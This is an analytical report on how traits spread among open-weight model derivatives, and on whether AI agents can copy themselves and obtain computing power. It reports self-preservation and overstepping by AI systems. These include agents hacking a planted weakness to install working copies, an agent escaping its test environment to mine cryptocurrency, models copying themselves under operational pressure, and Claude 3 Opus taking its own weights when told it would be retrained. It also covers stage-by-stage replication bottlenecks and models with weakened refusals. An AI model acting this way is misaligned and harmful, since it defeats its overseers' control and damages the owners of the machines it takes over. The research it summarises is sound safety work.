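Answering this requires measuring quality separately from popularity. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) did this in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* for the descendants of four base models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They aimed to sample 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters from each family, taking the 300 most popular of each type and 100 others at random. Some families had fewer than 400 adapters and many models failed to run, which left just over 2,000 models.

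Every model answered the same 2,500 questions, which covered science, general knowledge, common sense, programming and school mathematics. The researchers compared models only within a family, so that they cost about the same to run. They defined a "hidden gem" as a model outside the top 1% by downloads, in the top 1% by performance, and better than every model in the most downloaded 1%.

They found one in every family, for each of the five subjects and for overall performance. These are the overall results:

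| Family | Best popular model | Hidden gem | Rank of the official release | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 73.2% | about 57th | 479 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 79.1% | 30th | 650 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6% | 69.6% | 62nd | 280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3% | 74.7% | 41st | 617 |

Some gaps in individual subjects are larger. In mathematics, a little-used Llama derivative scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version.

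Kahana and colleagues conclude that users do not reliably find the best models. This is convincing for Mistral, where the gap is 14 points. It is less certain for the Qwen families, because the researchers chose the best models using the same questions on which they report the scores, and the top scorer among several hundred models has usually had some luck. If 650 equally good models answered 2,500 questions independently and averaged 78%, the top one would beat that average by about 2.5 points by chance alone. The real effect of chance is smaller, because the models share ancestors and answered the same questions, but an advantage of 0.8 points could easily disappear on a new set. Retesting the best models on new questions would settle this.

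The results also show a clear link between popularity and quality. The official releases beat 78% to 95% of the models in their families. In the Qwen2.5-3B family, a model picked at random scored 58.8% on average, about 13 points below the best official release. Most people who download an official release therefore get a decent model, even if a better one exists.

If downloads count as offspring, the selection term in the Price equation is the average score weighted by downloads minus the plain average. The official Qwen2.5-3B releases have over 80% of their family's downloads. As a rough calculation, if 80% of downloads went to a model scoring 71.6% and the rest to models averaging 58.8%, the weighted average would be 69.0%, about 10 points above the plain average. That would be strong selection, but the result would be the same if everyone had picked the official release for its name without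 looking at any scores.

### Default, fame, early lead or quality?

People's tendency to use the official release is the best explanation for inequality within a family, and it may be a sensible habit. Of the 24 gems that Kahana and colleagues identified, 19 had no performance documentation, and only two had documentation relevant to the skill being tested. Someone who wanted a better model would have to test hundreds of candidates. The researchers' improved search method usually finds one of the top three with an average of 50 questions per candidate, but for the Llama family that still means collecting about 31,000 answers, which few people would do to gain three points.

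The official release also comes before all its descendants, so the effect of its early lead is hard to separate from the effect of its official status. Cases where a developer replaces an official release with a new version could help separate them. People should switch to the new version quickly if they choose by official status, but if accumulated popularity matters more, the old version should keep attracting new users even though its replacement is equally official and at least as good.

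The uploader's fame also helps, but it doesn't explain everything. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. After 30 days, GLM-5, a very large Chinese model, had 20 times as many downloads as that model. GLM 4.7, from the same well-known developer, never matched the tenth-ranked model's downloads during the period they tracked. Fame could also have helped the Llama derivative that did so well in mathematics, because its maker was Nvidia, one of the best-known companies in AI, but Nvidia had also published its score on that test. Identical weights uploaded by different accounts would provide a cleaner comparison, since any difference in downloads could not come from the model's behaviour.

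A model family can also lose an early lead. Llama's share of new fine-tunes and adapters fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. If developers chose models only because they were already popular, Llama should have kept its lead. New releases seem to give developers a reason to reconsider, at least when they choose between families.

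Hugging Face's ranking could create popularity as well as reflect it, but none of these studies recorded which models the site showed to whom. To test this, Hugging Face could take pairs of new models with the same parent, size and licence, and show a randomly chosen member of each pair higher in its search results for a week. If the promoted models kept gaining more downloads than their counterparts after the week ended, visibility would have created a lasting advantage. Adding to the displayed download counts of randomly chosen models would similarly test the effect of an early lead.

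Quality probably matters more between families than within them. Chinese open models overtook American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and in total downloads in late July 2025. Part of the delay is because a running total takes time to catch up, and Chinese developers were also releasing many models in convenient sizes. Still, the order is what one would expect if people respond to quality. Lambert and Brand argue that even a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model available. The hidden gems are evidence against this within families, where information about performance is scarce, but it could well hold between families, whose scores anyone can look up.

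If so, selection acts mainly on the releases of a few large developers, and the many thousands of community derivatives hardly compete on quality. Publishing test scores for a random sample of little-known derivatives would show whether lack of information is the reason. If the high scorers then gained downloads and the low scorers didn't, a good public leaderboard could make selection among derivatives much stronger.

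## Which traits spread among open-weight derivatives?

A trait can spread among derivatives through selection, or just because the people who modify models like adding it. To separate the two, one can compare the trait's share among all new derivatives, among downloads, and among the models developers later use as parents.

Suppose modifiers publish 1,000 derivatives in a month, and 300 of them give short answers. Over the next year, the 1,000 models have 200 children. If 60 of those children come from short-answering models, the trait's share among parents is still 30%, so the trait is popular with modifiers but gives no advantage. If 120 do, the share doubles to 60%. If each parent counts once per child, the trait's share among parents minus its share among all 1,000 models (here 30 percentage points) is the selection term in the Price equation.

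These invented numbers show three patterns to look for:

| Pattern | Share of new derivatives | Share of downloads | Share of parents, counted once per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion among modifiers | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Popular dead end | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Selection | 30% | 45% | 60% |

A rising share is necessary but not sufficient evidence of selection, because the short-answering models might have had an early lead, or a famous uploader might have made most of them. The best comparison is between derivatives of the same parent released in the same month. No available survey gives all three shares for a single trait, so for now the test has to use several incomplete sources.

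### Small and compressed models

People want models that run on their own computers, and compression does users little harm apart from some lost accuracy. By May 2026, Hugging Face had 176,000 models in the compressed GGUF format, according to its chief executive, Clem Delangue. Uploaders added about 5,100 a month from October to February, then about 9,200 a month in March and April. The site was growing by very roughly 76,000 models a month, so about one in eight new models was in GGUF format.

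The AI Wire reports that the number of repositories declaring GGUF as their software library grew by 464% in seven months. Delangue's numbers imply that the total number of GGUF models grew by only about a third in eight months, so much of the 464% may come from uploaders filling in a label they used to leave blank.

Compressed models are common among new models but seem to make up a smaller share of downloads. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, surveyed 8,608 language models whose makers had apparently weakened their refusals. Quantized models made up 47.5% of them but had only 10.1% of the downloads. Their share is probably smaller still among parent models, because Laufer and colleagues found that quantized models rarely have derivatives of their own. Compressed models stay common because people keep making them from uncompressed ones.

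Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready copies of other developers' models, is an exception. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. That implies it has more than Meta, which has about 58,000. Developers may choose Unsloth's copies because they are easy to modify, which would be selection. But Unsloth also makes popular fine-tuning software whose example notebooks load its own copies, so many developers may just be using the default.

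Unlike compression, size passes almost perfectly from parent to child, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights. Counting fine-tunes by size therefore shows which sizes of parent model developers picked. Nobody seems to have compared that count with the sizes of the models that were available.

Small models get most of the downloads, even among leading language models. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights have 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion have 1%. The small models include tools that aren't chat models, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for search engines and had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Among the leading language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion weights have about 75% of downloads.

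Small models also get more downloads in total because developers release more of them. Hugging Face tried to correct for this in its spring report by comparing typical top-ten models of each size. Those with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion, and automated tests account for some of that gap. The median size of downloaded models rose from 326 million weights in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion. Small size probably helps a model get downloaded, but most of the 83% reflects how many small models there are and what people use them for.

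### Models that refuse less

Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests. Other people publish versions that answer anyway, often labelled "uncensored". Some users have good reasons to want fewer refusals. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the site's staff tried to analyse the captured code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines.

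Other uses are harmful. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. It adds that nobody fully knows how people use these models, because the models run on private computers.

Estimates of the number of uncensored models depend on the search. Sokhansanj's 8,608 models came from 1,303 accounts and made up about 0.4% of everything on Hugging Face in September 2025. His search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may refuse requests as often as other models do. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,104 candidates but did not confirm that all of them were uncensored. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) counted 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early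 March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. They used GPT-5 to sort the search results and did not check its decisions by hand.

The measurements of behaviour are more solid than the counts. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests, on topics such as fraud and disinformation, to 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The modified models produced errors or nonsense only about 3% of the time, so losing their refusals had not obviously broken them. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj on all but one.

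The trait can also pass to descendants. In Sokhansanj's test, the most compliant model was a merge that refused less often than one of its parents. Merging can therefore strengthen this trait as well as dilute it, although one case doesn't show which is more common.

It is much less clear that refusing less helps a model reproduce. The models in Sokhansanj's survey with known download counts had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but they give no figure for ordinary models. One producer also raises that average. Its 192 originals had about 1,800 copies made by other people, or more than nine each, while the rest averaged about two. Compressed copies also rarely have offspring, so a high copy count may be weak evidence of fitness.

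Fashion and easier tools explain much of the growth. In November 2025, a new program made the modification much easier, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. That rise could have happened without more demand. It belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

Chinese models were the parents of 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, when Qwen was also becoming the usual parent for derivatives of every kind. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people modifying models chose Qwen mainly because it was widely used.

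The 1,643 applications that Garcia and colleagues found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are a better measure of demand. Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the new program added many extra models to Hugging Face, and it coincided with the growth of Ollama, software that installs a model with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications. So people seem to choose among models that refuse less by how easy they are to run. GPT-5 classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

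Compressed copies also help these models survive attempts to remove them. One account that had published 936 copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues say copies persist elsewhere. Surviving copies matter to anyone trying to limit harm, even if they never have descendants.

A fair test of selection would pair each uncensored model with an ordinary fine-tune of the same parent from the same month, then count the fine-tunes and merges derived from each. Without this comparison, the evidence shows that uncensored models are numerous and that some people want them, but not that refusing less makes people more likely to build on a model.

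### High benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Users want capable models, so they have good reason to look at the scores. But a model can score well because it has already seen the answers, which is called contamination. Anyone who picks such a model for real work gets a worse one than they expected.

Public leaderboards once allowed something close to selective breeding. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked thousands of open models, and developers could merge the top models, submit the result and try again. *ConStat* (2024) introduced a test for inflated scores, which compares a model's results on a benchmark with its results on other questions that measure the same skill. By this test, the top three models with 7 billion weights had scores inflated by an estimated 10% or more on three benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, common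 sense and science questions.

This can happen without cheating. As with the hidden gems, the top scores among thousands of entries usually reflect some luck with the questions. People who merge models often add to the effect by trying many settings and keeping the ones that score best.

Suppose the models on a leaderboard differ in real ability with a standard deviation of 2 points, and in how well they suit the test with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two are independent, their variances of 4 and 16 add up to 20, so ability accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. Parents chosen for scoring 10 points above average would then be about 2 points above average in ability.

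Their descendants might also keep the other 8 points, which came from luck, as long as the leaderboard reuses the same questions. A model's lucky fit to those questions comes from its weights, which its descendants start with. Luck normally disappears in the next generation, but here it can be inherited and raise scores each time. Testing the models on new questions would immediately reveal that these points came from luck.

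Test answers can also enter a lineage through its base model. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024), researchers looked for questions to which a model gave an unusually high probability when the answer options appeared in one particular order. That suggests the question was in the model's training data. By this measure, 42% of a Chinese medical benchmark had leaked into Qwen2-72B, and Qwen models had a very high risk of leakage on all four benchmarks in the study.

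*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models that could still reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed. They warn that people who build on a public base model can't assume it is free of leaked benchmark data.

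A memorized test matters more in a popular base model than in an obscure merge, because thousands of fine-tunes may start with the same unearned advantage, even if their makers never saw the test. None of these studies tracks leaked answers from a base model to its derivatives, but Ogawa and colleagues found that fine-tuned models keep much of their fit to a parent's training text, and a leaked test is part of that text. Someone could check directly by taking a base model that recites test questions and counting how many its fine-tunes and merges still recite.

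The case for selection is stronger for high benchmark scores than for refusing less, because leaderboards give developers an explicit reason to reuse high-scoring models. However, no one has counted how many derivatives each scored model had. Selection on scores also can't act on most derivatives, since most of the overlooked models that Kahana and colleagues identified had no published scores. Qwen's popularity as a parent may not come from inflated scores, because it also offers many sizes and a permissive licence.

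### Holding a user's attention

People return to chatbots they enjoy talking to, but also to ones that flatter them or make it hard to leave. Users may want both kinds at the time, so the length of a conversation doesn't show whether it was good for the user. Sokhansanj cites reports that connect chatbots with worsening delusions and, in some alleged cases, suicide.

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbot characters, showed early on that a platform can optimize for attention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained a second model on signals from past conversations to score possible replies by how engaging they were likely to be. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In trials with groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention,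 the share of users who came back, by more than 30%.

The same chatbot wrote all the drafts, so this was selection among replies rather than among models. A company would be breeding models to hold users' attention if it dropped the ones that lost users and commissioned new derivatives of the ones that kept them. It would have the data it needed and a direct financial reason to do this.

Once someone has downloaded a model from Hugging Face, neither the site nor the model's maker can see how long they talk to it. A gripping role-play model might still gain derivatives because users recommend it, but the link between holding users' attention and being built on is much weaker than on a companion app.

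Limited evidence suggests that role-play is a small niche among applications built on uncensored models. Garcia and colleagues found that 76 of 1,643 applications were for sexual role-play and 16 were for sexual storytelling. These averaged 3.7 GitHub stars, compared with about 7 for all the applications. Their developers used existing models and contributed no original ones, so even a successful application may leave no derivatives. This evidence doesn't show whether derivatives that hold attention better have more derivatives of their own.

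### Competition for safer models

Competition doesn't always favour risky traits, and a safer one can spread widely when it is also convenient. Older model files could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opened them. A newer format called safetensors prevents this and also loads faster, and Sokhansanj describes it as the most common format since the surge in new models that began in 2023. Developers may not have preferred parent models in this format, though, since software that saves files as safetensors by default would have had the same effect.

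Companies that run models for others may have stronger reasons to avoid risk. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 in October 2025. Providers may worry about their reputation or legal liability, or there may be little demand for renting a model that people can run privately at home. There is still some commercial interest in such models. The company Venice.ai commissioned one, and community accounts then made 73 compressed copies of it.

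Paying customers can also notice reliability for themselves. A business that sorts invoices with a model will find out if the model makes too many mistakes, and can switch to another. If developers then build on the models that businesses keep, reliability could spread by selection. This is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, because the surveys don't record which models businesses abandon.

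Honesty is harder to reward because a user often can't tell that a confident answer is false. Benchmark scores can also mislead without users noticing, but that problem is fairly simple to remedy. Qin and colleagues call for developers to routinely report how they removed test questions from their training data, and for evaluations to correct for leaks. If the main leaderboards adopted these practices, a model that had memorized the answers would lose its advantage, and developers would have less reason to build on it.

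## Can AI agents copy themselves and obtain computing power?

A derivative on Hugging Face spreads only when someone decides to download it or build on it. A self-copying agent could spread without such a decision, but it would have to do the work that developers and hosting companies do for a derivative. This work has four stages: reaching another machine, gaining use of it, setting up a working model there, and getting the copy to continue operating on its own.

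The last stage matters because only copies that can make further copies count towards fitness. An agent can do well on each stage separately and still be unlikely to complete all four. If it passes each stage 80% of the time, it completes all four only 41% of the time.

Researchers mostly tested the stages separately until May 2026, when *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported agents that completed the whole sequence. The team works with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley.

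### The first tests

In December 2024, Pan's group at Fudan University in China gave two models a harness and told them to replicate. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a working copy in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 9 of 10. When software conflicts or hardware errors interfered, the agents often shut down the conflicting programs or restarted the machine.

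Pan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. One of these, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. But as Air and colleagues point out, the agents had direct access to where the copy would run. Pan's team had already completed the first two stages for them.

RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, covers more of the process but splits it into separate tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, so a model with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 52%.

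The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives RepliBench results for seven leading models. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but they struggled to copy themselves onto the computers they obtained and keep their access. AISI does not claim that passing every separate task means a model could complete the whole process.

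### Palisade's test

In most of Palisade's trials, the agent ran on one of two simulated machines on an isolated network. The other machine ran a web application in which Air and colleagues had planted a single weakness. They prompted the agent to take control of that machine and install a working model and harness there without further help. They counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests.

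The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, where the agent can't reach the weights, so they installed the open model Qwen3.5-122B instead. These are some of the results, leaving out trials in which the agent refused the task:

| Model | Trials | Gained control | Weights in place | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
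| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% between Claude models released nine months apart. The older model, Opus 4, already gained control of the machine every time. The improvement came in the third stage, which involved transferring about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting the model to run. GPT-5 also gained control in nearly every trial but never produced a working copy.

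The 81% isn't a rate of self-copying, though. An Opus agent that spread this way would leave a population of Qwen models, which might inherit its instructions but none of its weights. The best result for a model copying itself is 33%, from Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 16 of 48 trials. That result is compatible with a true rate from roughly 22% to 48%.

The larger Qwen3.5-122B often failed to hand the copying over to a second agent. This handover was necessary because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. In 15 of the 30 trials in which the first agent gained control of the target, it never started the second. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to agents running out of room for text or hitting time limits during the transfer. They think a better harness might make agents more successful both at gaining control and at completing the copy after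 the handover.

Excluding refusals also raises the success rate considerably for some models. Counting them as failures lowers it from 81% to 72% for Opus 4.6, from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4, and from 33% to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B. The right figure depends on who starts the copying. Someone who deliberately launches a self-copying agent can choose from thousands of derivatives on Hugging Face with weakened refusals. Refusals would offer more protection if the operator didn't intend the agent to copy itself.

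### Copies that make copies

To test the fourth stage, Air and colleagues started new trials from machines that Qwen3.5-122B had set up. The copies could make further copies, but the success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The targets differed between rounds, so the copies weren't necessarily worse than the original. With only one attempt per round, an agent would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three rounds.

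Qwen3.6-27B did complete a chain of this length, across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave a single prompt to an agent on the first machine. The agent copied itself and the prompt to the second machine, its copy did the same to the third, and the next copy reached the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. One completed chain proves that this is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would succeed.

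Even a low success rate can sustain a population if agents can keep trying after they fail. Suppose a copy succeeds in 6% of its attempts. If it makes 20 attempts before someone removes it, it leaves 1.2 new copies on average, and the population grows. With only 10 attempts, it leaves 0.6, and the population dies out. Growth therefore depends as much on how quickly people find and remove the copies as on how skilled the agents are.

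### How realistic was the test?

The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one planted weakness and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders, and the prompt named the target. Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, and points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous.

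Air and colleagues argue that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. They add that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organization takes ten days to detect an intruder. An ordinary office would probably notice the transfer, but it has few machines that could run the model. A data centre full of suitable machines handles transfers of this size every day. The size of the weights therefore offers the least protection in the places most useful to an agent, though the owners of such expensive equipment may guard it better in other ways.

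Finding a target is probably a bigger obstacle. Even Qwen3.6-27B ran on an A100, an expensive data-centre chip, and few servers reachable from the internet have anything similar. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a test will probably be finding servers that are suitable, reachable and poorly protected. They didn't test this at scale, so the 33% is the chance of success for an agent that already has a target.

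In a minority of successful trials, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the parent's machine, although nobody had suggested it. This avoids a large transfer between the two machines but makes the agent dependent on a website that could block the download.

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto described a similar prototype. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 467*, Clark calls it a virus that runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more.

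### Cheap household devices

The shortage of suitable servers would matter less if a model could spread across household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps, but they made mistakes when they had to combine them.

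The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet, for about $55 each to test whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They divided Gemma 4, a Google model with about 26 billion weights, among the boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the combined speed as 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, a 200-token reply takes about eight and a half minutes.

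Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware went better. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried, which ranged from small developer boards to servers.

The test of the full sequence used eight simulated Android devices on a closed network, with password protection removed. An agent directed by GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

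According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes this as GLM-5.2 copying itself, which isn't quite accurate. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte. Each TV box has 4 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than 250 of them just to hold the model. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread in this test.

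Letting a small model ask Opus 4.8 for advice didn't help either, because the small model couldn't work out what to ask, according to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026). Notes from earlier copies were more useful. When instances of Qwen left notes for their successors, the success rate for installing a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. A harness can therefore pass on useful information even if the weights never change.

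Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Small models that carry their own weights from device to device might become possible soon afterwards. The forecast extends the trend of small models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability that the researchers themselves call a rough indicator, according to Infobae. A small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score and still fail at long sequences of steps, which small models had trouble with. GLM-5.2 also achieved its results on devices without passwords, so a small model that matched it might still fail on protected ones.

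Infobae adds that Anthropic sells closed models and gains from the idea that open weights are dangerous. That is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the tests, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

Such an agent would spread slowly at first. With Gemma 4 on the TV boxes, each new copy would take 71 to 150 hours (about three to six days) to set up. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies, which is 17 doublings from a single copy. Reaching that number would take between 7 and 15 weeks if every attempt succeeded, every copy kept finding new boxes and nobody removed any copies. Real growth would be slower, because none of these assumptions is likely to hold for long.

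Even then, according to Infobae, the whole network would have no more computing power than about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At Air and colleagues' prices, renting that many chips costs only about $100 to $160 an hour, so taking over millions of televisions would be a lot of work for a small saving. The main advantage would be persistence, since no single company could switch the network off.

### Paying for computing power

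An agent can also get computing power lawfully, by renting machines or by starting new ones with its operator's permission. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues gave models access to software that manages a cluster of machines. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. An agent with this access doesn't need to break into anything, though its operator may not have wanted the copies.

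Renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An agent that earned less than this would need someone to make up the difference. An agent that earned more could save up to rent a second machine and run a copy of itself there, but the copy would have to cover its own rent, perhaps by competing with its parent for the same work. A lawful population could therefore grow only as long as there was enough paid work for the additional copies.

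So far, this is mainly a scenario. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's suggestion that an agent on hijacked devices might cover its costs by selling its services through a freelancing site. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, the agent steals people's credentials for commercial AI services and uses those instead of hosting a model. The agent then wouldn't need to move any weights, but the AI company could cut off its access.

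According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining on someone else's hardware isn't evidence that the agent supported itself by renting a machine with the proceeds.

The RepliBench results suggest that using a cloud provider's website is not the main difficulty for an agent trying to obtain computing power. To show convincingly that an agent can support itself, a study would need payment records and server logs showing that the agent's own earnings covered its server rent for several months, without a person adding money to the account. None of these studies provides such records.

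### Has it happened outside a test?

People working on this knew of no self-sustaining case by mid-October 2026. In May, O'Reilly told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, nobody had released malware that copied a local language model from machine to machine. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. Neither statement is based on a systematic search or covers events after mid-October.

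The devices are clearly vulnerable. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that Anthropic cites as a precedent, grew to more than 2 million, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. Kimwolf shows that an AI agent would find plenty of devices to hijack, but not that it could run on them, because Kimwolf's operators didn't need a language model on each box.

AI agents may also lack the tendency to copy themselves, not just the ability. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Attempts seem to depend heavily on the situation. In an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in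 the control condition.

A person can supply the missing motive much more easily. Air and colleagues wrote the goal into a single prompt, and each agent in their chain passed it on to the next. If a self-sustaining case ever occurs, the first may well begin with someone deliberately giving an agent that goal.

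## Would self-copying agents evolve, or only multiply?

In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across a chain of machines, and the last copy had the same weights as the first. Computers copy files exactly, or detect the error and try again. A population that spread this way would grow without gaining new traits in its weights. Selection can still act if the population starts with more than one type.

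### Sorting types that never change

Suppose two self-copying agents run on different models. One type doubles every 4 days. The other doubles every 3 days but starts with only 1 copy for every 1,000 of its rival. After t days, the ratio of fast copies to slow ones is:

**2^(t/3) / (1,000 × 2^(t/4)) = 2^(t/12) / 1,000**

The ratio doubles every 12 days. Making up a thousandfold deficit takes about ten doublings, so the two types are equally numerous after about 120 days if both keep growing.

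This is selection, but the average growth rate can never exceed that of the faster type. As the slower type becomes rare, the variance that selection acts on disappears, and no agent that doubles every 2 days will emerge.

Real agents would also run out of hardware. The two million television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's scenario could hold only about 133,000 copies, whereas a single fast copy growing without limit would become about a trillion by day 120. A population of 1,000 slow copies and one fast copy would fill the boxes in about 28 days, when the fast type would make up only 0.5% of the copies. After that, sorting would continue only if copies kept disappearing and the two types competed for the empty boxes.

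The fast type might not survive that long. If each copy makes 1.2 new copies on average before someone removes it, a type that starts from a single copy dies out about two times in three, because the first few copies are often removed before they copy themselves. When copying is exact, no mutation can bring the lost type back.

### Five ways for a model to reproduce

Hintze's November 2026 preprint asks which forms of reproduction would allow more than sorting. It compares five:

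| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Multiplies but cannot evolve |
| Write a program that trains the child | The program | Errors in writing it | Training a tiny model | Evolves |
| Copy the weights and mutate them | The weights | Random changes to them | A file copy | Collapses, stops mutating or stalls |
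| Teach a new model | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the program | Days of computing | Slow, and loses knowledge |
| Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy | The weights and a training text | Changes to the text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

A language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't write them out for a child. For the second method, Hintze borrowed a solution from the mathematician John von Neumann, who reasoned that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself and must use it twice, first as instructions for building the child and then as text to copy into it.

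Here the description is a short Python program called the genome. A surrounding system, the box, runs the genome, which builds an untrained model and trains it to reproduce the genome's text. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and uses the output as the next child's genome.

The box picks each character at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so it sometimes picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. A model that has memorized its genome well makes fewer errors, so the mutation rate can itself evolve. The box stops a child from reading its parent's model file, so models can reproduce only through the genome.

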